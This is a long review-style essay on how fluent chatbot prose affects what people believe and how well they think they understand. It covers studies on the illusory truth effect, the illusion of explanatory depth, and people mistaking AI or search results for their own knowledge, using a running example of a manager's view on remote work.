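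Familiarity therefore made people surer of their answer even when they rejected the statement, but it raised their confidence most when they accepted it. People are very likely to accept a restatement of their own opinion. Stump and colleagues suggest that vague background knowledge works similarly to repetition. The claim that the California condor is the world's largest bird of prey sounds right to people who know that condors are large, even if they know nothing about other large birds of prey. A page from a chatbot can likewise link the manager's claim to many things she has heard about training, teamwork and office life.

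Even seeing a topic beforehand can make a claim about it more believable. In an experiment Schwarz describes, people who had come across the topic of a hen's body temperature were later more likely to accept a specific figure for it. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* models such judgements mathematically, assuming that people gather information until they settle on one of two answers. In one of its experiments, 81 people judged whether one-word answers to questions were true. When they had seen a question before, they read it faster and started out leaning towards "true".

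A chatbot usually returns the user's opinion in new words, and repetition still works when the wording changes. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, showed people trivia statements and later gave them paraphrases of these mixed with new statements. Half of the statements in this second round were in high-contrast print and half in low-contrast print. Participants rated how true they were on a scale from 1 to 6:

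| Difference in average truth rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar content compared with new content | +0.43 | +0.82 |
| High contrast compared with low contrast | +0.10 | +0.24 |

Familiar content affected truth ratings much more than clear print did. When participants rated how pretty the statements looked, print contrast mattered more. People seem able to distinguish between kinds of ease and to rely more on the kind that seems relevant to the question. So when a reader judges the manager's page, an attractive layout should matter less than how easily she can follow the meaning. But the manager has been thinking about remote work for a year, so one more restatement would probably have less effect than repeating a fact about Gulliver's travels that participants had first seen a few minutes earlier.

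### Learning to treat ease as a sign of truth

One explanation for these results is that people learn from experience to associate ease with truth. If the true statements they encounter are usually easier to process than the false ones, ease is a reasonable guide to truth, and they will learn to use it. Vogel and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach tested whether people could learn the opposite. He trained participants on statements that were false when the print was easy to read and true when it was hard to read. Afterwards, they judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones, the reverse of the usual effect. In a later experiment, Silva and colleagues gave people similar training and then presented print contrast and repetition together. Participants applied the reversed rule to print contrast but still treated repetition as a sign of truth.

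The explanation assumes that true statements feel easier to process. Five experiments with 712 participants tested this. People rated true statements as easier to read than false ones, and found true calculations easier to read and listen to. Ease was related to what people believed, but true statements felt no easier than false ones when participants did not know which were true.

A page arguing that remote work lowers productivity may read smoothly to the manager partly because she already agrees with it. If she takes that smoothness as further evidence, she counts her belief twice. A colleague who disagrees might find the same page harder to read and take the difficulty as a sign that it is wrong.

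AI may also weaken whatever connection there was between good writing and knowledge. When people had to write every page themselves, a clear explanation may have been some evidence that the writer understood the subject. A chatbot can write clearly about almost anything, so the clarity of its prose is almost no evidence that it is right. Unkelbach's result suggests that people could learn this too, but during training his participants could see which statements were false. The manager seldom finds out whether a page about remote work was right.

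Some psychologists doubt that ease makes repeated statements convincing. Unkelbach and Rom argue that people judge a statement by whether it matches connections already in their memory. In one of their experiments, people who had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera responded faster to the claim that it was *Falstaff*, but believed it less. If speed measures ease, the *Falstaff* claim had become easier to process but less convincing. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easily people see the words and how easily they fit the meaning into what they know, and that only the second should affect judgements of truth. On either account, a chatbot can make the manager's claim more convincing by connecting it to things she already believes.

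### When ease has less influence

Ease of reading most affects whether a statement seems true when it varies from one statement to the next. Dechêne and colleagues, whose work Stump and colleagues cite, found the truth effect only when participants saw easy and difficult statements mixed together. Someone who reads smooth chatbot prose all day may therefore stop being influenced by its smoothness. But the manager had just tried to put her view into words herself, and the chatbot's version was noticeably better than hers.

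People also discount the feeling of ease or difficulty when they attribute it to something irrelevant. Schwarz reports that when readers realised a text was hard to read because of its typeface, the difficulty no longer affected their opinion of what it described. The manager could similarly remind herself that the chatbot writes this well about everything.

What people know also affects whether a statement seems true, although researchers disagree about how much. Fazio and colleagues concluded that repetition makes statements more believable even to people who know better, because people judge a statement by how easy it is to process before they draw on what they know. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) reports two experiments with 324 participants that were better suited to comparing this explanation with the alternative, that people use their knowledge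 first. The results favoured the alternative. Knowledge offers less protection on a contested subject like remote work, where most readers have no firm answer to recall.

Attention to accuracy can remove the effect. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found that repetition no longer made advertising claims seem truer when people focused on the claims' accuracy. This held whether participants saw a lot of advertising or a little. People who ask a chatbot to develop an opinion may not focus on accuracy when they read the result, especially if they want to use it in a meeting.

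Some effects of wording have not held up in later tests. In a thesis on truth effects, Henderson ran two experiments on whether concretely worded statements seem truer than abstract ones, as earlier work had suggested, and found no effect large enough to matter. A feature of AI prose that seems likely to make it persuasive may therefore have very little effect.

Ease may even help people spot falsehoods. In *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency* (2024), 1,019 people either read an article in simple or complex language or named two or eight technology leaders, then judged whether 20 statements were true. Those who found the first task easier felt better able to understand current affairs, and people who felt this way were slightly better at telling true statements from false ones.

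The improvement through this route was tiny, at 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations on a measure of accuracy. Participants also rated their understanding of current affairs after judging the statements, so the judging may have affected how capable they felt. The ease also came from an earlier task, whereas a chatbot's smooth prose contains the claims the reader has to judge. Still, the experiment gave no sign that reading easy text makes people careless about what they read next.

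### Length, detail and tone in AI answers

AI prose can differ from a person's own draft in several ways besides being easier to read. Suppose the manager has written that new employees learn less when they work from home. A chatbot can make this easier to read by using simpler words. It can also make it longer by spending four sentences on the point instead of one, more detailed by citing a survey, or more confident by calling the harm "undoubtedly" serious. Only the survey gives her a new fact to weigh. A confident tone is informative only if the chatbot uses it more often when it is right. Longer text usually takes more work to read, so if length makes a claim seem more true, that is not evidence that ease does.

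Steyvers and colleagues varied length and tone separately. In one part of their study, 179 people judged responses of three lengths and three levels of confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and the briefest responses gave only the answer and the level of confidence in about nine words. Participants thought an answer was more likely to be correct with each increase in length, but they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, they would be more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the briefest responses. Guessing would give 50%, and the difference between 54% and 57% was not reliable.

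The tone of the explanation also had a strong effect, which suggested that matching it to the LLM's own confidence could help users. An LLM assigns probabilities to its possible answers, but users don't normally see these probabilities. A right answer had a higher probability than a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues selected the trials in which the explanation's tone happened to match the LLM's probability, for example where it had written "I am not sure" about an answer it gave a low probability. In these trials, participants' confidence was closer to the true accuracy of the answers, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

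The researchers made this selection after the experiment, so nobody had used a chatbot that always chose its wording this way. Participants' own answers also didn't improve, because they knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The LLMs were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than current models.

In that study people judged an LLM's answers. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 Americans for their own views first. Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate factual claims and controversial opinions, read an AI response to each, and then rated it again. The AI was always right about the facts, and on the opinions it took the participant's side half the time. A low-detail response gave one fact and one source, while a high-detail response gave at least two of each as well as statistics.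 An LLM then rewrote the responses in a hedged or an assertive tone without changing their content. The results for tone were as follows:

| Tone of the AI response | Average movement towards the AI's position | Chance of changing sides, compared with a hedged tone |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged ("I'm not sure") | 10.6 points | – |
| Neutral | 15.6 points | Higher |
| Assertive ("undoubtedly") | 13.2 points | No significant difference |

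A neutral tone was the most persuasive. An assertive tone moved participants further than a hedged one but did not make them significantly more likely to change sides. High detail moved participants about 3.7 points further than low detail and made them more likely to change sides. Part of that movement may have been justified, because the high-detail responses contained extra facts and sources. The extra movement from tone was not justified, because the content was the same across tones.

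In 28.7% of all trials, or about half of those in which the AI agreed with participants, they became surer of their view after it agreed. Some of them might have given a higher rating the second time anyway, and no group rated the claims twice without reading an AI response for comparison. In 19.3% of trials, participants moved away from the AI's position, sometimes because they had misunderstood it. When Wu and colleagues measured the effects of tone and detail, they combined cases where the AI agreed with participants and cases where it disagreed. Participants who disagreed with the AI had further to move, so the averages don't show which tone would most strengthen the manager's existing view.

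Explanations can raise confidence much more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants saw its answer to one question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a related one, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They then read GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

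Some participants gave up a correct prediction because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer. But participants always saw the explanation after their first prediction, so some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about the question again. They also rated their confidence in predictions about an LLM, and might have been less easily swayed about their own opinions.

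### The missing test of polish

None of these experiments varied only the polish of an AI text that supported the reader's own view. A researcher could do that by writing a second version of the manager's page with the same facts, length and tone but clumsier sentences. People who already agreed with the page would read a randomly chosen version and report their credence and certainty before and after. A third group would spend the same time thinking about the subject without a page. If both versions raised confidence equally, and by more than thinking alone did, the reasons on the page would be responsible rather than the polish.

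Readers might also miss part of the argument in the clumsy version, so the researcher would need to check that both groups understood it equally well. Readers might assume that a person wrote the clumsy version and a chatbot wrote the polished one. Telling everyone that a chatbot wrote the page would help separate the effect of the writing from the effect of its supposed author.

Older research suggests that the effect of polish alone would be modest. In the experiments by Vogel and colleagues, clear print raised truth ratings by only 2% to 5% of the scale, even for trivia that people had little other basis for judging. Good writing could have a larger effect than clear print because it makes the meaning easier to follow. But the manager can also draw on her own experience, so ease of reading alone seems unlikely to raise her confidence by 15 points. It could contribute more if the page also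 made her feel that she now understood how remote work affects productivity.

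## The illusion of explanatory depth

After reading the chatbot's page, the manager may feel that she understands how remote work lowers productivity. But people tend to overestimate how well they can explain how something works, an error that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. People usually discover the error when they try to give the explanation themselves, so someone who leaves the explaining to a chatbot may not discover it.

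### How a zipper works

Rozenblit and Keil began by teaching participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes what came next:

1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
2. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, showing how each step caused the next.
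3. They answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
4. They rated their understanding again.

In several versions of this procedure, people rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. Other researchers have since found the same in experts and in children. The drop is often modest. In a later experiment on government policies, which also used a seven-point scale, ratings fell by an average of 0.37 points.

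Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) or narratives (the plots of films). This may be because knowledge of mechanisms is harder to check. People can find out in a second whether they know the capital of Chile by trying to recall it. To check whether they know how a zipper works, they have to spend several minutes writing out an explanation, which few people ever do.

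Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people initially rate their understanding so highly because they notice an object's visible parts and overlook the hidden ones, and because they mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes the second mistake as swapping a hard question for an easier one. Someone who can't connect a phone to a wireless speaker and asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, the manager knows that two projects slipped after her team went home, and she could easily mistake that for knowing how it happened.

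Rozenblit and Keil saw the illusion as different from general overconfidence, which would make a person overrate her memory for capitals as much as her understanding of how zippers work. In Moore and Healy's terms, the illusion is a kind of overestimation. It concerns a person's own ability to explain, whereas the manager's 75% concerns remote work.

The illusion also differs from holding a false theory. Trying to explain something can reveal a gap in what a person believes, but it won't necessarily reveal a mistake. Suppose one person believes that magnets hold a zipper's teeth together. She can write out this theory in full, so her rating of her own understanding may not fall, even though the theory is wrong. Another person believes nothing false about zippers but gets stuck after writing that the slider pushes the teeth together, so her rating falls.

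### How a policy works

Many opinions depend on beliefs about how something works. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked whether people hold strong political views partly because they overrate their understanding of the policies. They had 198 Americans rate how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax, sanctions on Iran and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants then explained step by step how two of the policies would work and rated their understanding of those two again. Their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45.

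Opinions became more moderate too. The average extremity of the positions of 87 participants, who stated them both before and after writing their explanations, fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 3. These participants might have felt obliged to tone down their answers after explaining poorly, so the other 111 stated their positions only afterwards. Their average was 1.19, also below the first group's initial 1.41.

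Participants whose ratings of their own understanding fell most tended to be less certain of their positions afterwards. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that explaining made people uncertain and that the uncertainty made them more moderate. But participants rated their certainty only once, after explaining a policy, so the experiment could not show directly that their certainty had fallen.

In a second experiment, 47 people explained how policies work and 65 listed reasons for their positions. Giving a reason may not require knowing how a policy works. A supporter of a flat tax can write that everyone should pay the same rate without knowing what the tax would do to public revenue. Listing reasons lowered claimed understanding only slightly, mainly among people who could not think of a reason, and did not change how extreme people's positions were. Earlier research had suggested that listing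 reasons makes opinions more extreme, but in this experiment it did so only when the reason was itself an evaluation of the policy.

Fernbach and colleagues also offered participants a 20-cent bonus, which they could keep, turn down or donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among those who started with the strongest views, people who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than people who had explained how the policy would work.

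The moderating effect has not replicated well. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the findings and records both as failures. Crawford and Ruscio ran three close, preregistered replications in 2021, and none of the key effects was statistically significant. Walker and colleagues reported in 2023 that exposing the illusion did not reduce extremism. The original evidence was also fairly weak. In the first experiment, extremity fell by only 0.13 points among people who rated their positions twice, and the comparison between explaining and listing reasons included 112 people. It is therefore doubtful that explaining a policy makes people's opinions more moderate. There is better evidence that it lowers their claimed understanding, though perhaps not for the reason Rozenblit and Keil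 proposed.

### Explaining one thing and doubting another

Trying to explain how one thing works can make people less confident that they understand other things too. In the first of three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one of them and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had explained and also for the five they had not. The usual account, that people who try to explain a zipper notice what they don't know about zippers, would not explain the drop for the other five.

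People may simply give lower ratings the second time they are asked. In the second experiment, with 327 participants, some people typed a paragraph describing a room instead of explaining a device. Their ratings also fell, but only about half as much as the ratings of people who had explained a device. Fernbach and colleagues had no such comparison group in their first experiment. If half of their 0.37-point drop also came from answering the same question twice, explaining would account for less than 0.2 points. That estimate may understate the effect of explaining, since most earlier studies with comparison groups had found little or no drop in those groups.

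The third experiment mixed devices with natural phenomena and political questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American. The effect still spread from one subject to another. In two cases, people claimed more understanding of what they had explained and less of everything else. For example, those who explained a speedometer became surer that they understood speedometers but less sure about the other five items, a drop that a gap in their account of speedometers can't explain.

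Meyers and colleagues offer two interpretations. People may have a separate illusion about each subject, and failing to explain one thing may make them feel generally ignorant, which exposes the other illusions. Or there may be no special illusion, only general overconfidence, and failing to explain something reduces it. Rozenblit and Keil's contrast between knowledge of mechanisms and other kinds of knowledge, if it is real, is evidence against the second interpretation.

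*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis that extends this work, found that only part of the contrast held. People overestimated their knowledge of familiar film plots after all, but not their knowledge of common procedures. When the items to be rated included procedures, the illusion disappeared for every item. The thesis also used ChatGPT to judge the quality of people's explanations. The more people had overrated their ability to explain an item, the further their rating for it fell, but only for items they had explained.

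The thesis concludes that failing to explain something shows people particular gaps in their knowledge of that subject and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. Only the first effect depends on what they know about the subject. If the manager felt less sure about remote work after failing to explain a zipper, she would have learned nothing about remote work, though her new rating might happen to be more accurate.

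The general feeling of ignorance can still affect opinions. In an earlier study described by Meyers and colleagues, after people tried to explain an economic issue, they moved their opinions further towards a consensus when it came from economists than when it came from the public. Trying to explain how a helicopter takes off had the same effect. Failing to explain something may therefore make people more willing to listen to experts, even if it doesn't make their opinions more moderate.

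### Understanding and the feeling of understanding

These experiments measure how far people's sense of understanding differs from their ability to explain. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish understanding from the sense of understanding. Someone understands why planes fly if they grasp how the relevant facts fit together well enough to answer questions or make predictions. The sense of understanding is the feeling of having grasped this. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's experiments to argue that people often have the feeling without the understanding, and that scientists may be as prone to this illusion as anyone else.

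Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that people accept explanations because they feel right, and that this feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. Ptolemy had this feeling when he placed the Earth at the centre of the universe, and the physician Galen must have had it when he blamed melancholy on black bile. Darwin, who was right, found natural selection satisfying too. People can also learn without the feeling. In experiments on speech, listeners recognised words faster in voices they had heard before, without knowing that they had learned anything about the voices.

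Trout traces the feeling of understanding partly to overconfidence. In one study, when people put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. He also traces it to hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, researchers asked people how likely various outcomes were. Three to six months afterward, 84% of participants misremembered their estimates as more accurate than they were.

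Explanations usually come after the event, so hindsight can make them seem more obvious than they are. The manager already knew that two projects had slipped when she read that remote teams lose informal communication, and that alone could make the explanation seem obvious to her. If both projects had finished early, a page about remote teams having fewer interruptions might have seemed just as obvious.

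The philosopher Henk de Regt (2004) objects in *Discussion note* that Trout gives understanding too small a role. On de Regt's pragmatic account, understanding matters for knowledge because it involves the skills that scientists need to work with their theories. A formula is of little use to a physicist who can't see how to apply it. This is a good reason to value understanding, but it doesn't show that the feeling of understanding is reliable. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* points out that both philosophers identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. The manager could feel that she can do these things without being able to do them.

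Trout also suggests that people may take the feeling as a signal to stop looking for explanations. This idea is central to the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's essay *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021). Nobody can investigate everything, so people need a quick way to decide that they have thought enough, and Nguyen proposes that they often rely on a sense of clarity. They keep investigating while they feel confused and move on once things seem clear. Anything that gives people a sense of clarity without understanding can therefore lead them to stop before they find the flaws.

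Understanding a subject makes it easier to sort new cases, see connections, come up with explanations and pass them on to others. Nguyen argues that a system of ideas can imitate all of this, and can do so better if the system doesn't have to be accurate. A conspiracy theory explains every event with one story. Grade averages and citation counts make education and scholarship easy to compare, and people may come to use these measures where they aren't appropriate.

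Such metrics can cause harm even if nobody intends it. Nguyen compares them to an excellent pastry shop, which is a bad environment for someone trying to eat healthily even though the baker means well. People can correct the error where mistakes are obvious, as when a bridge falls down, but mistakes about moral questions and complicated social ones are seldom that obvious.

However, Nguyen's claim that clarity ends inquiry is a hypothesis, and he accepts that it needs more empirical study. Clarity might sometimes prompt inquiry instead. Once the manager sees how new employees could learn by overhearing colleagues, she has a new, specific question to ask about her own recent hires. Confusion can also end an inquiry, because people give up. Nguyen's remedy, growing suspicious of ideas that seem too clear, could make people doubt true explanations, which often feel clear too. But people lose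 little by ignoring the feeling of clarity when a chatbot has written the explanation, because its false explanations can feel as clear as its true ones.

### When a chatbot does the explaining

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so what follows about AI is an inference from them. People overrate their understanding of how things work, and they find this out by trying to explain. Writing down an opinion is one of the few times they might try. If the manager had written her own page, she might have got as far as "new staff learn less at home" and found that she couldn't say what they fail to learn, or how that delays a project. Because the chatbot wrote the page, she never gets stuck, so nothing lowers her estimate of her own understanding, and reading the page may raise it.

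*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as information becomes easier to get, partly because people may mistake a shallow AI explanation for a deep one. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests, citing Rozenblit and Keil, that people are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated their understanding before anyone had explained anything, so their experiment only weakly supports this claim.

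There are also reasons to doubt the inference. A good explanation teaches people something, and if the manager can now say how poor training delays projects, she is right to claim more understanding. A chatbot also spares people the test of explaining how something works only if they would otherwise have tried, and she would probably have just listed reasons for her view. In the experiment by Fernbach and colleagues, listing reasons lowered claimed understanding much less than explaining the mechanism did. And an explanation that set out every step from working at home to lower output, and marked the steps nobody has established, might make her feel she understood less than she had thought.

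If the inference is right, people who first write their own account of how remote work affects productivity should lower their ratings of their understanding, while people who read a chatbot's account first should keep theirs or raise them. The readers' ratings should then drop when they have to explain the subject without looking at the chatbot's account. If their ratings don't drop and their explanations are good, they learned something and there was no illusion. The difference should be small for procedures, so asking a chatbot how to cook pasta should do little harm. The findings of Meyers and colleagues also suggest that people who let a chatbot explain one subject would miss the general feeling of ignorance that comes from struggling to explain it themselves, and so should stay surer of their understanding of other subjects than people who had struggled.

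The prediction about opinions has much weaker support. The failed replications suggest that people's positions may hardly move even when they realise they understand less than they thought. They might still become less certain of those positions, which would matter more for the manager's 75%, but the evidence for that is a correlation from a single experiment. Researchers have begun to test how chatbots affect people's estimates of their own knowledge. The manager may find out how well she understands her own argument if a colleague at the meeting asks exactly how working from home delayed the two projects and she has to answer without the page.

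## Mistaking a chatbot's knowledge for one's own

The manager may have learned part of the answer to her colleague's question about the two delayed projects from the chatbot's page. But if she came to the meeting feeling well prepared, she may also have thought she knew things that were only on the page.

People who mistake a chatbot's knowledge for their own think they could have given its answers themselves. They can be wrong about that even when every answer is correct, so this mistake is different from trusting the chatbot too much. The manager could make either mistake without the other. She might be sure the page is right but know she couldn't have written it, or feel like an expert on remote work while still doubting that it lowers productivity.

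### Confidence after searching the web

Psychologists first studied this mistake in people who used search engines. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Fisher, Goddu and Keil ran nine experiments. People who had looked up explanations online rated their ability to explain unrelated topics higher than people who had not searched did. Learning can't account for the difference, because their searches didn't cover those topics.

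Researchers usually explain this with transactive memory, the way couples and teams divide up what they need to remember. One partner tracks birthdays and the other tracks bills, and each may come to count the other's knowledge as their own. A search engine resembles a partner who knows almost everything and answers immediately.

*People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reported eight experiments with 1,917 people. Those who had used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own thinking and memory (what psychologists call cognitive self-esteem). They also predicted that they would score higher on a later test without the internet, but they did no better on it (Reynolds, *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*, 2021).

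Another of these experiments tested how well people remember where answers came from. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, participants looked up answers with either Google or Wikipedia. They then went through 70 questions, 50 of which they had seen before, and said whether they had answered each from their own knowledge or from the internet. The Google users made more mistakes and more often said they had known something that they had found online.

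Ward suspects that the speed of search causes the effect. Google can supply an answer before people notice that they don't know it, and the effect weakened when participants had to write down their own answer first or wait for the results. Hamilton and Qi likewise found in *Search Fluency Mistaken for Understanding* that instant answers raised people's confidence in their own knowledge, even on unrelated topics. A page about remote work takes longer to read than the name of a capital city, so the manager has more time to notice that its contents are new to her.

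In *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated in four experiments the finding that people who search for explanations rate their explanatory ability higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. They also looked for the cause. Pictures on the web pages did not explain the difference. In the last experiment, some participants did not search but saw a list of results with short text previews before they read the explanations, and they were as confident as those who had searched.

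A brief preview may therefore be enough to make an explanation feel familiar, and people may mistake that familiarity for knowledge. If so, the effect can occur without people confusing what is in their own minds with what is on the internet. It could also occur when someone types a rough opinion into a chatbot and reads a fuller version seconds later, since her draft is a kind of preview.

Searching also gives people correct information, so some of their added confidence is justified. *Impact of Web Searching and Social Feedback on Consumer Decision Making* reports on 905 answers that people gave to health questions before and after a web search. The share of correct answers rose from 70% to 83%. But people were confident in 82% of their wrong answers after searching, compared with 55% before. When they were wrong both times, they reported more confidence after the search in 52% of cases.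 Something similar might happen to the manager, although some of these people might have become surer just from answering the question twice.

### The same explanations with and without ChatGPT

A chatbot and a search engine usually give people different texts. If chatbot users then overrate their knowledge more, the cause could be the conversation or simply a clearer explanation. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, avoided this problem by writing the explanations beforehand with ChatGPT. They assigned 102 university students at random to three groups and gave each student four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work:

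1. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared explanations. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from. The control group received no explanations.
2. The students rated from 1 to 7 how good an explanation they could give.
3. They wrote their explanations and rated them on the same scale.

As in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, a fall in the rating is a sign of the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell most in the ChatGPT group, by 0.54 points more than among students who had read the same texts on a screen and 0.90 points more than in the control group. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a paper on the same experiment, reports that the ChatGPT users also wrote shorter and less accurate explanations than the screen readers.

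Because the texts were identical, better wording or additional facts can't explain the difference between the ChatGPT users and the people who read them on a screen. But unlike the other group, the ChatGPT users asked for the explanations, received them in a chat and knew that they came from an AI. Any of these could have affected how confident they felt or how carefully they read.

The ChatGPT users' poorer explanations also complicate the result. Suppose a student who used ChatGPT and a student who read from the screen both predict a rating of 5. The ChatGPT user then writes a weak explanation and rates it 3.5, while the other student writes a better one and rates it 4. The ChatGPT user is more overconfident, but only because she learned less from the text, not because the chat raised her opinion of herself. This distinction matters little for the meeting, since the manager would be equally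 unprepared whether the chat had inflated confidence or reduced learning.

The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only about 34 students. The 0.54-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.030), but the data are compatible with a true difference of about 0.05 to 1 point. The four questions also covered little material. Unlike ChatGPT in normal use, the chatbot returned prepared texts and could not answer follow-up questions. Answers to such questions might have helped some students find the gaps in their knowledge before they rated it.

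### Lower confidence after using ChatGPT

Kara Dudley discussed how AI-assisted searching affects confidence and curiosity in a talk at the University of New Hampshire's *George M. Haslerud Undergraduate Research Conference* (2026). An honours thesis at the university that spring reported two experiments, one with 223 students and one with 290 people recruited online, whose result looks like the reverse of Aslanov and Felmer's. Some participants used ChatGPT to find answers to questions, and others thought about the answers without outside help. When both groups then rated how well they could explain the answers to new, unrelated questions, the ChatGPT users were less confident.

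The experiments measured different things, however:

| What people did | Comparison group | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the web | People who did not search | Ability to explain unrelated topics | Higher after searching |
| Got explanations from ChatGPT | People who read the same texts on a screen | Their explanation of the same question, before and after writing it | Larger fall with ChatGPT |
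| Found answers with ChatGPT | People who thought unaided | Ability to explain unrelated questions | Lower with ChatGPT |

Both ChatGPT results can be true. A student might read about zippers in a chat and overestimate how much she has learned, while the chatbot's impressive answers make her feel less knowledgeable about everything else. The New Hampshire results would contradict Aslanov and Felmer only if participants had explained what they looked up and had proved accurate in judging their own knowledge of it.

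The New Hampshire result conflicts with what Fisher and colleagues found for web search. Both studies measured confidence about unrelated topics, but the effects went in opposite directions. Either how people get information matters, or one of the findings is less general than it looks.

Some independent evidence suggests that conversation makes a difference. Hamilton, Ward and Yao (2025), in *Mind or Machine?*, found that using a search engine raised cognitive self-esteem, but getting online information from a digital agent did not. In a second experiment, an agent with human features seemed to lower it, compared with an agent without them or with thinking alone. *Mind or Machine?* suggests that a conversation makes it clearer which knowledge belongs to the user and which to the machine.

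The comparison group could also explain part of the New Hampshire result. Using ChatGPT may have lowered confidence, or thinking about the questions alone may have raised it. The second possibility seems less likely because Meyers and colleagues found that trying to explain one thing made people doubt their understanding of others. But those participants had to write an explanation, and people who only think about an answer may never discover what they don't know.

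The ChatGPT users' lower confidence wasn't necessarily more accurate. If they could explain the new questions as well as anyone else, they may have become underconfident. But their lower confidence is evidence against the prediction that using a chatbot makes people feel more knowledgeable in general.

### Test scores with ChatGPT's help

Other experiments ask people how well they have done on a test with AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave 246 Americans 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the entrance exam for American law schools. A ChatGPT window stood beside each problem, and participants had to send it at least one message before they answered. They estimated several scores before and after the test:

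| Problems solved, out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Participant without AI | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |

The actual score without AI comes from an earlier study of 3,543 people who took the same test. ChatGPT seems to have helped, since participants solved about 3.5 more problems than that group, but they also overestimated their own scores by 3.5 problems.

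Participants' other answers suggest that they had not mistaken ChatGPT's ability for their own. They thought they would have solved only 11.6 problems without AI, and using ChatGPT did not change that estimate. Their largest error was about ChatGPT, whose score they overestimated by four problems. Someone who mostly copies ChatGPT's answers and thinks it gets nearly 18 of 20 right will expect a high score. Most of the overestimate of their own scores was also there before the test began, when they already expected to solve 16 problems.

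The way people used ChatGPT fits this explanation. According to HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, they usually sent one message per problem, often the question itself, copied in, and accepted the answer, so they had little evidence of their own about which answers were wrong. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

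A second experiment, with 452 people, added a group that worked without AI and a bonus for participants who estimated their own score correctly. Dolan reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (2025) that the AI users again scored higher and again overestimated their scores. Because they did so even with the bonus, carelessness is unlikely to explain the error. Participants using AI were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

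Among people who worked without AI, the weakest performers overestimated their scores the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. Among AI users, strong and weak performers overestimated by similar amounts, and a statistical model of the results showed no such pattern. In the raw scores from the first experiment, the lowest scorers still overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest by 1.7, but the highest scorers had 16 right, which left them little room to overestimate.

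Both experiments used problems from one test, and the first used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. A better model would probably bring participants' scores closer to their estimates without making participants better at judging its answers.

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of this research, Koch (2026) argues that AI improves what people produce more than what they understand, and that people then judge themselves by what they produced. The LSAT participants' estimates of their unaided scores did not change, which is hard to reconcile with the second claim. An experiment by Li and colleagues, which Koch also describes, supports that claim better. It found that people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI expressed, and that those who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after they stopped working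 with it.

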